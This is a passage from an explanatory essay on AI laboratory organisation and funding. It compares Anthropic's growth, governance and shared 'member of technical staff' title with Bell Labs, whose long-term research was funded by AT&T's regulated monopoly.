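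Anthropic was once a company of this kind. It spent about two years on research and fundraising before it released Claude. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A research company that succeeds may therefore become a large laboratory that must divide its compute between research and customers.

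Anthropic's founders have tried to keep control over which experiments get chips. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders will jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters after it sells shares to the public. Four of the seven co-wrote the paper that presented the Kaplan scaling rule. However, a separate trust generally has the power to choose most of the board, and shareholders do not vote on which experiments get chips.

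### One title for researchers and engineers

OpenAI, Anthropic and several of the newer companies call many of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff". Anthropic has explained on its recruitment pages that large models ended the old division between the two jobs. A researcher with an idea about a large model has to work in the same code as the engineers who keep its training stable. Owen's interviewees described their jobs similarly.

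Giving researchers and engineers the same title can also encourage them to move between research and engineering. If "researcher" carried higher status, good engineers would try to become researchers, and researchers might think debugging beneath them. A shared title also helps employers by making it harder for rivals' recruiters to identify their most important staff.

The title "member of technical staff" is evidence that laboratories don't want a fixed division between people who have ideas and people who carry them out, but it is weak evidence that everyone contributes equally. OpenAI sorted the people who made o1 into ranks, and employers pay some members of technical staff many times as much as others. The engineering half of the job is also changing quickly. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so a title based on writing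 code would now describe very little of what the company's engineers do.

### Bell Labs and its monopoly

The title comes from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, which people often treat as the model of a great industrial laboratory. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor there in 1947, in a group led by William Shockley, and Claude Shannon published his theory of information there in 1948. They worked alone or in small teams inside a very large organisation, which at its peak in the late 1960s employed about 15,000 people, around 1,200 of them with doctorates. Most of the others developed equipment for the telephone network. The transistor depended on metallurgists who knew how to prepare germanium.

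AT&T could afford long-term research because it had a regulated near-monopoly on American telephone service. Its local companies contributed a small percentage of their revenue, its manufacturing arm paid for development, and customers covered much of the cost through their telephone bills. No rival could take those customers while a researcher spent five years on a problem. The company could also use its staff's discoveries in an unusually wide range of equipment, from switches to undersea cables.

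No AI laboratory has that kind of protection. Google's search profits and Meta's advertising profits come closest to providing it, but both companies are racing others to build much the same models. Safe Superintelligence has no customers to distract it, but its money will run out unless investors provide more.

To settle an antitrust case in 1956, AT&T agreed to license its existing patents, most of them free of charge, to American companies. The public had paid for the research through telephone charges and could then use much of it. Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that the licensing increased later invention by other companies, though not in telecommunications equipment, where AT&T still dominated.

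After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, Bell Labs gradually came to depend on companies that faced ordinary competition. These companies moved its research closer to their products, and in 2008 its owner, Alcatel-Lucent, withdrew from basic research in semiconductors and materials physics. Competition was only part of the cause, because a collapse in telecommunications spending had already badly weakened the business.
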